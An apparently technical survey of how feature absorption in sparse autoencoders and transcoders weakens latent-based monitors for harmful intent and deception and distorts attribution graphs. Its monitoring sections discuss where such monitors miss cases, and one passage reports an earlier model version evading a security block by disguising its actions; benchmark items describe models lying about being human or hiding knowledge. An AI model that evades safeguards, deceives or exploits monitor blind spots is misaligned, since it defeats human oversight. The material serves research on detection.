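A latent has a value at every token, and a monitor can use the highest value in a text, so one activation is enough to flag it. The monitor can therefore still work when absorption affects only some of the relevant tokens. In the earlier prompt with a series of S-words, the "starts with S" latent failed to activate only on "short", so a monitor checking whether the prompt contained any S-word would have given the right answer.

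Suppose that five tokens in a request express a harmful concept, and that absorption stops the general latent for that concept from firing on each token with probability 0.5. If the five tokens are independent, the general latent fires on at least one of them in about 97 per cent of such requests. But a request about an absorbed subtopic may refer to that subtopic throughout, so that the same specific latent fires instead each time and the general latent never fires.

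Using the maximum also gives the latent more chances to fire wrongly. If it fires wrongly on 0.01 per cent of tokens, independently, it will raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of 500-token texts. Reducing that to 0.1 per cent would require a per-token rate of about 0.0002 per cent. An operator would normally achieve this by raising the threshold, which discards the weak firings that partial absorption leaves behind.

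### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing latents on a realistic monitoring task, recognising prompts where the user wants the model to do something harmful. The label depended only on the user's intent, not on whether the model complied.

The researchers expected dense probes to do better on familiar data. But they thought latents might do better on new kinds of prompt, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental properties of its training set.

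They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. They took harmful training prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones, which were ordinary instructions, from Alpaca. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

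This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. A further 3,850 examples tested out-of-distribution generalisation. These came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were absent from training.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training set | Generally worse than the dense probe |
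| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |

Using five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar prompts. Choosing latents by their difference in average value worked about as well as choosing them with an L1-penalised probe.

The original dictionaries may have performed poorly because they were trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own chat responses. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on real chats. This improved the single-latent classifiers considerably, and the best of them came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to it. Training new dictionaries entirely on chats worked no better than fine-tuning. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference either, so a lack of suitable training text probably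 wasn't the main problem.

Latents did help to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these corrections slightly favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the same differences.

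They also tried taking each latent's highest value over the prompt. This generally worked best, but only slightly better than reading the latents at the marker that ends the user's turn. They suggest that the model gathers information about harmful content at that marker. If so, the other tokens may do little to compensate for a latent that does not activate.

### How much absorption could account for

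Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes trained on the original activations, presumably measured in AUC.

| Dictionary | Training set | Test set, familiar prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

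Absorption leaves a concept's direction in the reconstruction, so it can't by itself explain the loss of 0.048 on new prompts. The dictionary may have failed to capture information the probe uses on those prompts. Or the probe trained on reconstructions may have learned a slightly different direction that worked on familiar prompts but transferred badly. Applying the original probe to the reconstructions would help separate these explanations.

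Absorption could still contribute to the remaining gap, between the reconstruction and a classifier that uses a few latents. Smith and colleagues list it among the known flaws of SAEs but don't measure it in this experiment. They suggest other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may depend on the judgement of whoever labels the data. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. Its latents may also represent accidental properties of the data as cleanly as the real signal, in which case training a sparse classifier wouldn't favour the signal.

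An AUC doesn't show how a classifier's failures are distributed. A loss of 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.95, could mean that harmful and harmless prompts overlap a little on every subject. It could also mean that the classifier works perfectly on 90 per cent of harmful prompts and can't distinguish the other 10 per cent from harmless ones. The second case would be much worse for a monitor if the 10 per cent shared a subject. Recall for each subject at a fixed false-alarm rate would show which case applies.

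### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment showed about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, with a clear latent for every concept, might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He saw little reason to have expected that they would, and thought that if they don't, this is a limitation of interpretability in general.

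Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the decision wasn't based on this experiment alone. Several other attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown problems such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He also defended the choice of task, arguing that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly worse result than the dense probe's, but he took the large gap to mean that the latents didn't capture the right concepts. He left open whether the SAEs were flawed or harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model.

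Marks's argument makes the experiment weaker evidence about the quality of the dictionary, and so about absorption, but it doesn't make the latents more useful as monitors. A detector for harmful requests has to work on new prompts, and on this task the dense probe was the one that did.

Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has labelled data that isolates the behaviour of interest. For example, it might be hard to collect data that separates a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks the user believes. A person could then read the labels on latents and decide which latents a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had earlier applied this idea by removing latents related to gender from a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. Marks acknowledged that this demonstration was less impressive because simply deleting gendered words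 later proved effective on the same task.

Absorption could also interfere with this use. If a latent for "actress" has absorbed part of the gender direction, switching off the latents with "gender" in their labels will leave that part in the classifier. The person removing latents would have to check both the labels of the remaining latents and the directions they add to the model's activations.

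### Comparisons on deception

Deception is harder to label than harmful requests, because a false statement counts as a lie only if the model represents it as false. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared dense probes with probes on latents in Gemma 2 27B. They read the activations at layer 31 of 46 and used a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents. The training data were 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test data were four parts of Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies told by language models:

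- In Convincing Game, the model tries to persuade the user of something that contradicts its own belief, such as that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, it denies knowing the user's gender.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, it gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, it denies having hazardous knowledge.

The results for logistic regression were:

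| Test set | AUC, dense | AUC, latents | Recall, dense | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Gender Secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Moustafa and colleagues tried seven types of probe. Averaged over the seven, AUC was 0.01 higher with latents than with dense activations on Convincing Game, equal on Harm-Pressure Choice, and 0.02 to 0.04 lower on the other two sets. The clearest result in favour of latents was on Convincing Game, where a simple probe that uses the difference between the average deceptive and average truthful activations had an AUC of 0.63 on latents and 0.53 on dense activations. Moustafa and colleagues instead describe the harm-pressure sets as the main exception, but latents never improved AUC by more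 than 0.01 there.

This experiment can't establish that absorption lowered recall, though absorption could explain the result. Recall was measured at a fixed probability threshold of 0.5, where the two kinds of probe may have had different false-alarm rates. In Convincing Game, for instance, the AUCs were equal although recall differed by 7 percentage points. The probes could also use every latent in the dictionary, so they could give weight to absorbing latents as well as to the main one.

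The larger problem is that neither kind of probe worked well. Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and the probes clearly beat that only on Convincing Game. The AUCs of 0.35 and 0.31 mean that the probes tended to give lies lower deception scores than truthful answers. The activations still contained information about deception. For each test set, the researchers asked the model a follow-up question about its answer and trained a probe on half of the resulting activations. On the other half, this probe reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.92 with both dense activations and latents. The main difficulty was therefore transferring from one kind of lie to another, and we can learn little about what latents lose by comparing two detectors that both fail to transfer.

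Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also compared the two approaches on deceptive behaviour and, according to Smith and colleagues, found that dense probes did better.

Some latents clearly separate deceptive from truthful conditions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks out the two latents at each layer whose activity differs most between truthful and deceptive instructions. On a dataset of true and false claims, these latents were almost always active under one kind of instruction and suppressed under the other. This doesn't show that they have good recall for deception in general. The deception always followed an instruction to deceive, so a latent could separate the two conditions by responding to the instruction. Choosing the latents with the largest difference also favours those that fit the particular dataset.

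Using many latents can reduce the risk of missing a specific kind of lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector built from 1,598 latents whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". The detector takes the highest, lowest and average value of each latent over a response and feeds them to a logistic regression. Selecting latents this way can include those for specific kinds of lie, but it would miss an absorbing latent whose description names only its subject, such as insurance claims.

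### When the wording of a request changes

A user can express the same request in many ways, and a monitor should give the same result each time. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how latents respond when the wording, format or surrounding text of a prompt changes but the request stays the same. Across 27 SAEs from eight language models, they found that activity shifted between latents in consistent ways.

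To test how this affects a monitor, they trained linear classifiers on latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful prompts. They used 1,200 prompts for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They then kept the classifiers and their thresholds fixed and applied them to altered versions of the test prompts.

The AUC stayed above 0.90 under every type of alteration, yet between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of decisions changed. This can happen because the AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold. An operator who tracked only the AUC might not notice that a monitor's decisions on the same requests had changed.

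A small share of the latents accounted for much of the change. The two classifiers gave weight to 415 and 862 latents respectively. For each prompt and type of alteration, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents that shifted strongly and consistently. These accounted for 43 per cent of the measured change in the Gemma classifier and 56 per cent in the Llama classifier. Restoring the selected latents to their original values in the classifier's calculation corrected about 72 per cent of the errors on altered prompts in both models.

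The errors also tended to recur on the same prompts. Mei and Ma measured how far one group of alterations moved each prompt's score towards the wrong side of the threshold, and did the same for a separate group of alterations of the same types. The two measurements were strongly correlated (0.92 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama). This fits the concern about repeated requests, because a monitor's errors on different versions of one request are not independent. However, some of the errors are false alarms rather than misses, and the study doesn't group them by subject.

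Mei and Ma cite absorption as one reason why related inputs can activate different latents, but their main experiments don't measure it. Rewording a prompt can also change the model's own activations. Running a dense probe on the same altered prompts would help show how much of the instability comes from the dictionary. If the probe's decisions changed just as often, absorption probably wouldn't explain most of the instability.

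### How developers use latents

The clearest public examples of developers using latents in safety work come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits based on mechanistic interpretability. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it had experimented with SAE latents, attribution graphs and other methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

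The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview goes further, with a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor".

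Anthropic used these latents partly to examine episodes that had already attracted attention. In one, an earlier version of the model acknowledged that a security block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising its actions. The card, as quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reports that latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was aware of being deceptive, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

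Absorption does limited damage to this kind of investigation because the researchers already had the episode, and a latent that fired gave them extra evidence about it. If one latent had failed to fire, another might still have fired. The same latents would need much more testing before anyone could rely on them to find unnoticed episodes or to conclude that a set of transcripts contained none.

No developer appears to have published a recall figure for a latent that it uses in a safety audit or monitor. Such figures would be hard to obtain, partly because confirmed cases are scarce. Anthropic, quoted in the forum post, said that the rate of these actions was very low, even in the earlier versions. Even if a latent fired on all of 30 independent, confirmed cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

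Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how an audit could go wrong. A safety team examines the 1,000 latents that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contribute to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. However, latents with harmless-looking descriptions could still contribute. Absorption is one possible cause, since an absorbing latent's label may name only its specific subject. Barez and colleagues recommend that such a team state how much of the model it examined and limit its claim to that part.

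### Whether absorption affects safety latents

No published study appears to have shown absorption in a latent for deception or harmful content. The claim that it occurs there is inferred mainly from spelling tasks and toy models. Barez and colleagues warn that absorption makes a latent an unreliable detector of its concept, but their examples are "starts with S" and "short". Anthropic's latents for topics such as brain sciences had low recall, but nobody has shown that absorption was the cause.

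The inference is reasonable, because the incentive to absorb comes from the sparsity penalty and doesn't depend on what the features mean. How strongly it applies to harmful content is less certain. The word "short" always starts with S, but a latent for scams may fire both when someone wants to write a scam and when someone wants to recognise one. If that latent's decoder also included the harmful-intent direction, it would add that direction wrongly in the second case, which reduces the incentive to absorb. A latent that fires only on requests to write scams wouldn't cause this error. Absorption in a harm latent therefore depends partly on how specific the dictionary's other latents are.

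Google DeepMind's experiment suggests a way to test this. Its dense probe was almost perfect, so a harmful prompt that the probe catches and the best single latent misses is very likely a real miss. Researchers could check whether these misses cluster by subject. For each cluster, they could look for a specific latent that supplies the probe's direction, then remove it and measure whether the model refuses less often. A drop in refusals would be good evidence of absorption, especially if refusals did not drop when they removed only the part of the latent outside the probe's direction. If they found no such latent, the misses would need another explanation, and adding latents for individual subjects to the monitor would probably not help it catch these prompts.

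## Reading an attribution graph when a general latent is missing

A monitor only has to detect whether a concept is present, but circuit analysis examines what the model does with it. The main tool for doing this on a single prompt is an attribution graph, in which each intermediate step is an active latent with a label. If the main latent for a concept is inactive on the prompt, its step will be missing from the graph even though the model carried it out.

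### How researchers build the graph

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) built circuits from SAE latents. The model's nonlinear blocks lie between these latents, so researchers have to estimate effects with gradients or ablations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced those blocks with transcoders, so researchers can calculate direct effects exactly once the model's other nonlinear parts are held fixed.

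Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

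Swapping the MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model. On test prompts, the 18-layer version chose the same next token as the original about half the time. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the denominators it uses to normalise activations. They hold both fixed.
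2. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it. With these error terms, the corrected version matches the original exactly on this prompt.
3. They create a node for each active latent at each position, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output token.
4. They calculate the edges between nodes.
5. They prune the graph to a readable size.

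The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's value. The weight wₛₜ adds up every route from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Apart from a constant, a latent's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph therefore accounts for the information that moved between positions, but not for why the model attended to those positions. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace their causes.

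To prune the graph, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. By default they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then prune the remaining edges in a similar way. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, whereas a 95 per cent threshold left 236.

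### Where the parent's edge goes

The earlier two-feature example shows how absorption changes these edges. Let t be the encoder direction of a later latent, which reads the parent feature with weight w = t·p and the child feature with weight v = t·c. On an input with both features, the faithful dictionary has two active latents, each with value 1, so the graph has an edge of weight w from the parent's latent and an edge of weight v from the child's.

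In the absorbing dictionary, the parent's latent has value 0 and therefore no edge. The child's latent has value √2 and decoder (p + c)/√2, so its edge is

√2 × t·(p + c)/√2 = w + v

The later latent receives the correct total, w + v, in both cases, and the model's output is the same. But the graph attributes to the child an effect that belongs partly or wholly to the parent. The calculation also holds for a transcoder, where p and c are the directions the MLP writes when its input contains the parent and child features.

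How misleading the result is depends on w and v:

| What the later latent reads | w | v | Edges in the faithful graph | Edges with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent only | 2 | 0 | Parent 2 | Child 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | Parent 2, child 1 | Child 3 |
| The parent, partly opposed by the child | 3 | −1 | Parent 3, child −1 | Child 2 |
| The parent, fully opposed by the child | 2 | −2 | Parent 2, child −2 | None |

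The first row matches the "short" case, where the model falsely appears to have memorised a spelling. In the last two rows, the model applies a general rule and then weakens or overrides it for a special case, as it might for a plural noun that doesn't end in "s". The graph with absorption doesn't show this conflict.

Partial absorption moves only part of the parent's edge to the child. In the toy example from Chanin and colleagues where the parent's latent fired at only 0.22, setting w = 2 and v = 1 would give edges of 0.44 from the parent and 2.56 from the child, instead of 2 and 1. The parent would still be in the graph, but it would look unimportant and pruning might remove it.

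Absorption also distorts the edges into the parent's latent. The latent's encoder is p − c, so a component that writes the parent feature contributes +1 and one that writes the child feature contributes −1. An ordinary graph leaves the latent out because it is inactive. If a researcher adds it by hand, the negative edge makes it falsely appear that the model suppressed "starts with S" on the word "short", even though the first-letter direction is still in the model's activations.

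### Effects on comparisons, pruning and ablation

A common way to find a general mechanism is to build graphs for many prompts and look for the latents they share. If a parent's latent is active on 90 per cent of relevant prompts, independently from prompt to prompt, it has only a 35 per cent chance of appearing in all of ten graphs. A researcher who kept only the latents common to all ten would probably discard it.

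A small attribution graph isn't evidence of a better explanation, because a dictionary with more absorption can produce smaller graphs for individual prompts. If 20 out of 100 S-words have their own absorbing latents, the graph for each of those 20 words has one node fewer than it would without absorption. But across all 100 graphs, 21 different latents carry out the first-letter step, where one would be enough.

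Pruning can remove much of a parent concept's influence from the graph when several latents share the parent's role. Suppose the parent concept accounts for 30 per cent of the influence on the output, and ten unrelated latents account for 7 per cent each. If one latent represents the parent, pruning at 80 per cent keeps it and seven of the unrelated latents. If ten latents represent the parent, with 3 per cent each, pruning keeps all ten unrelated latents but only three of the parent's. The most important concept then appears as three small nodes with less than a third of its real influence in total.

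Opposing effects also change the ranking, because pruning uses absolute values. In the third row of the table, the faithful edges have a total absolute size of 4, and the single edge that replaces them has a size of 2. If the later latent also receives 2 from elsewhere, the pair's share of that latent's total input falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

Ablating the parent latent is not a useful check on the graph, because the latent is already at zero and removing it changes nothing. Ameisen and colleagues often use a stronger test, multiplying a latent's value by a negative number, but this also has no effect on a latent at zero. A researcher could easily mistake these results for proof that the model didn't use the parent concept. Removing the child's latent removes all of w + v, which seems to confirm that the child was responsible.

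Ameisen and colleagues warn that their interventions are nearly certain to confirm direct edges, because with attention fixed each edge is a linear effect that the intervention reproduces. The real test is whether the later consequences follow. Even if they do, the result doesn't show which of the features in the child's decoder caused them.

### Twelve prompts ending in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues discuss absorption as a limitation of their method. They describe how specific latents can leave holes in a general one, producing something like a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". They offer this as an illustration and don't report testing such a latent.

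To measure splitting, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", then looked for a latent active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" latent would be. They found none. The latents also appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew.

This shows that no latent had perfect recall on these prompts, which is a demanding standard. A latent with an independent 90 per cent chance of firing on each prompt would have a 28 per cent chance of firing on all twelve. The result also doesn't distinguish splitting, where there is no general latent for "during", from absorption, where a general latent exists but fails to fire on some prompts where it should.

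The usual check for absorption is to look for another latent that supplies the missing direction. Here, that check would not distinguish absorption from feature splitting, because any latent that makes the model output "during" has to promote that word, so split latents would also pass. Better evidence of absorption would be a latent that fires on most of a larger set of prompts and fails to fire only in contexts that have their own latents.

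The distinction between splitting and absorption matters when reading a graph. A split latent still has "say 'during'" in its label, so a reader can see its role and group it with similar latents. An absorbing latent's label may not show its general role. The loss of generality in larger transcoders is consistent with either explanation, and so is the similar decline in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in larger SAEs.

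### Measurements of absorption in transcoders

The only direct measurements appear to be those of Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They used the SAEBench test for first letters to compare SAEs trained on MLP outputs with skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from the MLP's input to its output. Both used the TopK design. Averaging their scores over layers gives these results, where a lower score means less absorption:

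| Model | Layers tested | SAE | Skip transcoder | Layers where the skip transcoder scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 2 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 2 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between layers. In Llama, the SAE scored 80.7 at layer 0 and the skip transcoder 4.7, but at layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Transcoders without the shortcut, which the researchers tested only on Pythia, averaged 48.8. Paulo and colleagues conclude that transcoders and SAEs absorb to a similar extent and that the results are noisy. They hadn't expected transcoders to do better, because a transcoder changes what the dictionary predicts but not how it learns sparse latents.

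Nobody appears to have published a measurement for cross-layer transcoders, the kind behind Anthropic's graphs. Their training does contain the incentive. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for each latent is proportional to

tanh(k × decoder length × value)

where k is a constant. In the two-feature example with k = 1, the faithful pair incurs 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 and the absorbing pair incurs tanh(√2) = 0.89. The absorbing pair has the lower penalty for every positive k, and for large k its penalty approaches half that of the faithful pair. This gives a good reason to expect absorption in cross-layer transcoders, but no estimate of how often it affects a real graph.

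### Grouping latents into supernodes

The first repair is to treat several latents as one node, which Ameisen and colleagues do by hand. In their graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers combine them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes. An edge between two supernodes sums the contributions of the source's members and averages them over the target's members.

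Supernodes work well for split latents, but less well for absorption. Someone has to notice that a latent labelled "short" also belongs with "starts with S", which isn't apparent from the label. Even then, grouping can't divide the latent's edge. Including the "short" latent in the "starts with S" supernode credits the supernode with v as well as w, while excluding it loses w. Ameisen and colleagues add that manual grouping takes a lot of work, probably discards information and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

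*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the grouping. A language model writes four or five new prompts about the concepts in the original one, and a set of fixed rules sorts each latent by where it fires in them. For example, one latent may always fire on "Texas", while another fires just before the model would output "Austin". Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

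For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, the automatic method grouped 458 latents into eight supernodes, while human annotators had grouped 21 latents into five. The automatic groups carried 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output (the replacement score), compared with 30 per cent for the human groups.

Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups had the expected effects. They suppressed the latents for one state and boosted those for Texas to see if the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Texas groups and for 38 of 49 with the human ones. It never worked with random latents. Nobody had annotated the graphs for the other states, so their latents came from the automatic method in both cases. The experiment was therefore only partly a test of human grouping.

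The same kind of swap was less reliable in some other domains:

| Question | Pairs tested | Automatic supernodes | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

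In the supernode figures, a pair counts as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked after a search for a suitable strength. The random and influence-based controls also included a search over strengths, so the large gaps between the supernode and control results are good evidence that the groups match parts of the computation.

Birardi and Paulo's results are not evidence that their groups of latents recover absorbed concepts. The method considers only latents that are active on the original prompt, so it can't add a parent latent that didn't fire. It also names many latents after the word on which they fire most strongly, so a latent for "short" would form a group called "short". Birardi and Paulo tested the method only on questions that require two factual steps, and didn't measure how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds in the method's rules.

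### Finding silent latents with contrasting prompts

A second prompt can reveal a latent that is missing from the first prompt's graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and kept the latents that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. They found that latents for "can't answer" are inactive on known names because other latents suppress them.

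To look for absorption, a researcher could compare the graph for "short" with graphs for several other S-words. If a "starts with S" latent appears in most of them but not in the graph for "short", absorption may be the reason. Comparing "short" with only one other word could miss this, because that word may have its own absorbing latent, and the general latent would then be missing from both graphs.

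The latent may be silent because of absorption or because the model suppressed the concept, as with "can't answer". Both can produce a negative edge into the latent. If the cause is absorption, a dense probe on the activations still finds the concept's direction at its usual strength, whereas suppression should leave the direction weak or missing.

This method also requires some idea of which concept to look for, because a large transcoder has tens of millions of inactive latents on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that adding latents by hypothesis loses part of the appeal of attribution graphs, which can reveal steps nobody had thought of.

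### Working with the concept's direction

A researcher who has a direction p for the concept, for instance from a dense probe, can divide the absorbing latent's edge. If D is the latent's decoder direction and a its value, then

a (D·t) = a (D·p)(p·t) + a (D − (D·p)p)·t

The first term is the effect that passes through the parent's direction, and the second is everything else. In the two-feature example, the first term is √2 × (1/√2) × w = w and the second is v. These are the two edges of the faithful graph. Summing the first term over all active latents and error nodes gives the concept's total effect on the later latent, even if no latent represents the concept alone.

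The calculation takes more work with a cross-layer transcoder, because each latent has a separate decoder for each layer it writes to. The researcher therefore needs a direction for each layer and must trace t back through the fixed attention heads. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest a related method for behaviour that has no single output token, such as a refusal. A researcher would find a direction for the behaviour, with a probe or a difference in average activations, and calculate the edges into that direction. Researchers could do the same for an absorbed concept to find which earlier nodes produced it.

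The accuracy of the division depends on the direction. If p and c have a cosine similarity of 0.3 instead of 0, the formula assigns 1.3w to the parent and v − 0.3w to the child. A probe may also have learned a direction that predicts the concept but that the model doesn't use.

An intervention can test whether the model uses the "starts with S" direction. For "short", the researcher could remove that direction from the activations at the word and insert the "starts with T" direction at the same strength. The model's answer should change to T if it names the letter with a general mechanism, and stay S if it retrieves a memorised spelling. A random direction of the same size provides a control.

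This test should use the original model and allow attention to change. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after a change, the local replacement model's response resembled the original model's (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The same test could therefore give different results in the two models.

### Predictions for new prompts

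An attribution graph describes one prompt, so a claim about a general mechanism has to be tested on other prompts. The competing explanations of "short" predict different results there. If the model uses a general first-letter direction, inserting the T direction should also work on S-words the researcher hasn't examined, including those with no latent of their own. This prediction doesn't depend on the same latent being active on every prompt.

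Hanna and Ameisen applied circuit analysis to whole datasets of prompts in five Qwen-3 models. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", apparently because it already represents the word "accountant". The researchers read some graphs by hand, then wrote a rule to find the relevant latents in the rest. The rule selected latents that were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of their ten strongest examples. Removing these latents made "an" less likely where it was the right answer. Boosting them helped models that had answered wrongly, while boosting random latents didn't.

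A rule that selects latents by what they promote can find an absorbing latent that a search of labels would miss, but it can also miss some of the latents that matter. Hanna and Ameisen found that, for rhyming couplets, the models split a sound such as "-ayed" between latents for its vowel and latents for its final consonant. Their rule for finding these latents had fairly high precision but only moderate recall. When they suppressed the latents for one rhyme and boosted those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60 per cent. Some of that difference could come from latents the rule missed, which would still promote the old rhyme.

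### Agreement with known mechanisms

Attribution graphs mostly agree, at a coarse level, with what researchers have established by other means, which suggests that they are not seriously misleading. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) returned to a task that earlier work had explained, in which a model has to choose an end year later than a given start year. They compared the model's performance when they kept only the k most variable latents of one transcoder with its performance when they kept the same number of MLP neurons. They concluded that the transcoder gives a sparse and understandable approximation of the MLP. One latent, the 24th most variable, made performance worse, and they also reported the results without it.

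Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. This broadly matches earlier work on neurons, which described arithmetic as a collection of such heuristics. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for two-step questions in Gemma-2-2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model. But they did not find long-range rhyme planning in Qwen-3, as others had in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may be a real difference between the models.

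Agreement of this kind is weak evidence about absorption. It concerns groups of latents and the order of the main steps, whereas absorption moves credit from one latent to another within a step without changing the total. In the addition study, researchers could check each latent against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken a latent for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. Absorption encourages the same confusion between a specific concept and a general one.

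### Graphs built from neurons

Researchers can also build attribution graphs from the model's own MLP neurons. Transcoder training penalises the number of active latents, which favours turning off a general latent when a more specific one is active. The model's own training has no comparable penalty on active neurons. If a neuron graph for "short" shares a first-letter node with the graphs for other S-words but the transcoder graph doesn't, the transcoder probably caused the difference.

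Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many of their latents closely match a single neuron in both encoder and decoder. For all but one of the transcoders tested, these neuron-like latents made up at least 40 per cent of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much less common in early layers.

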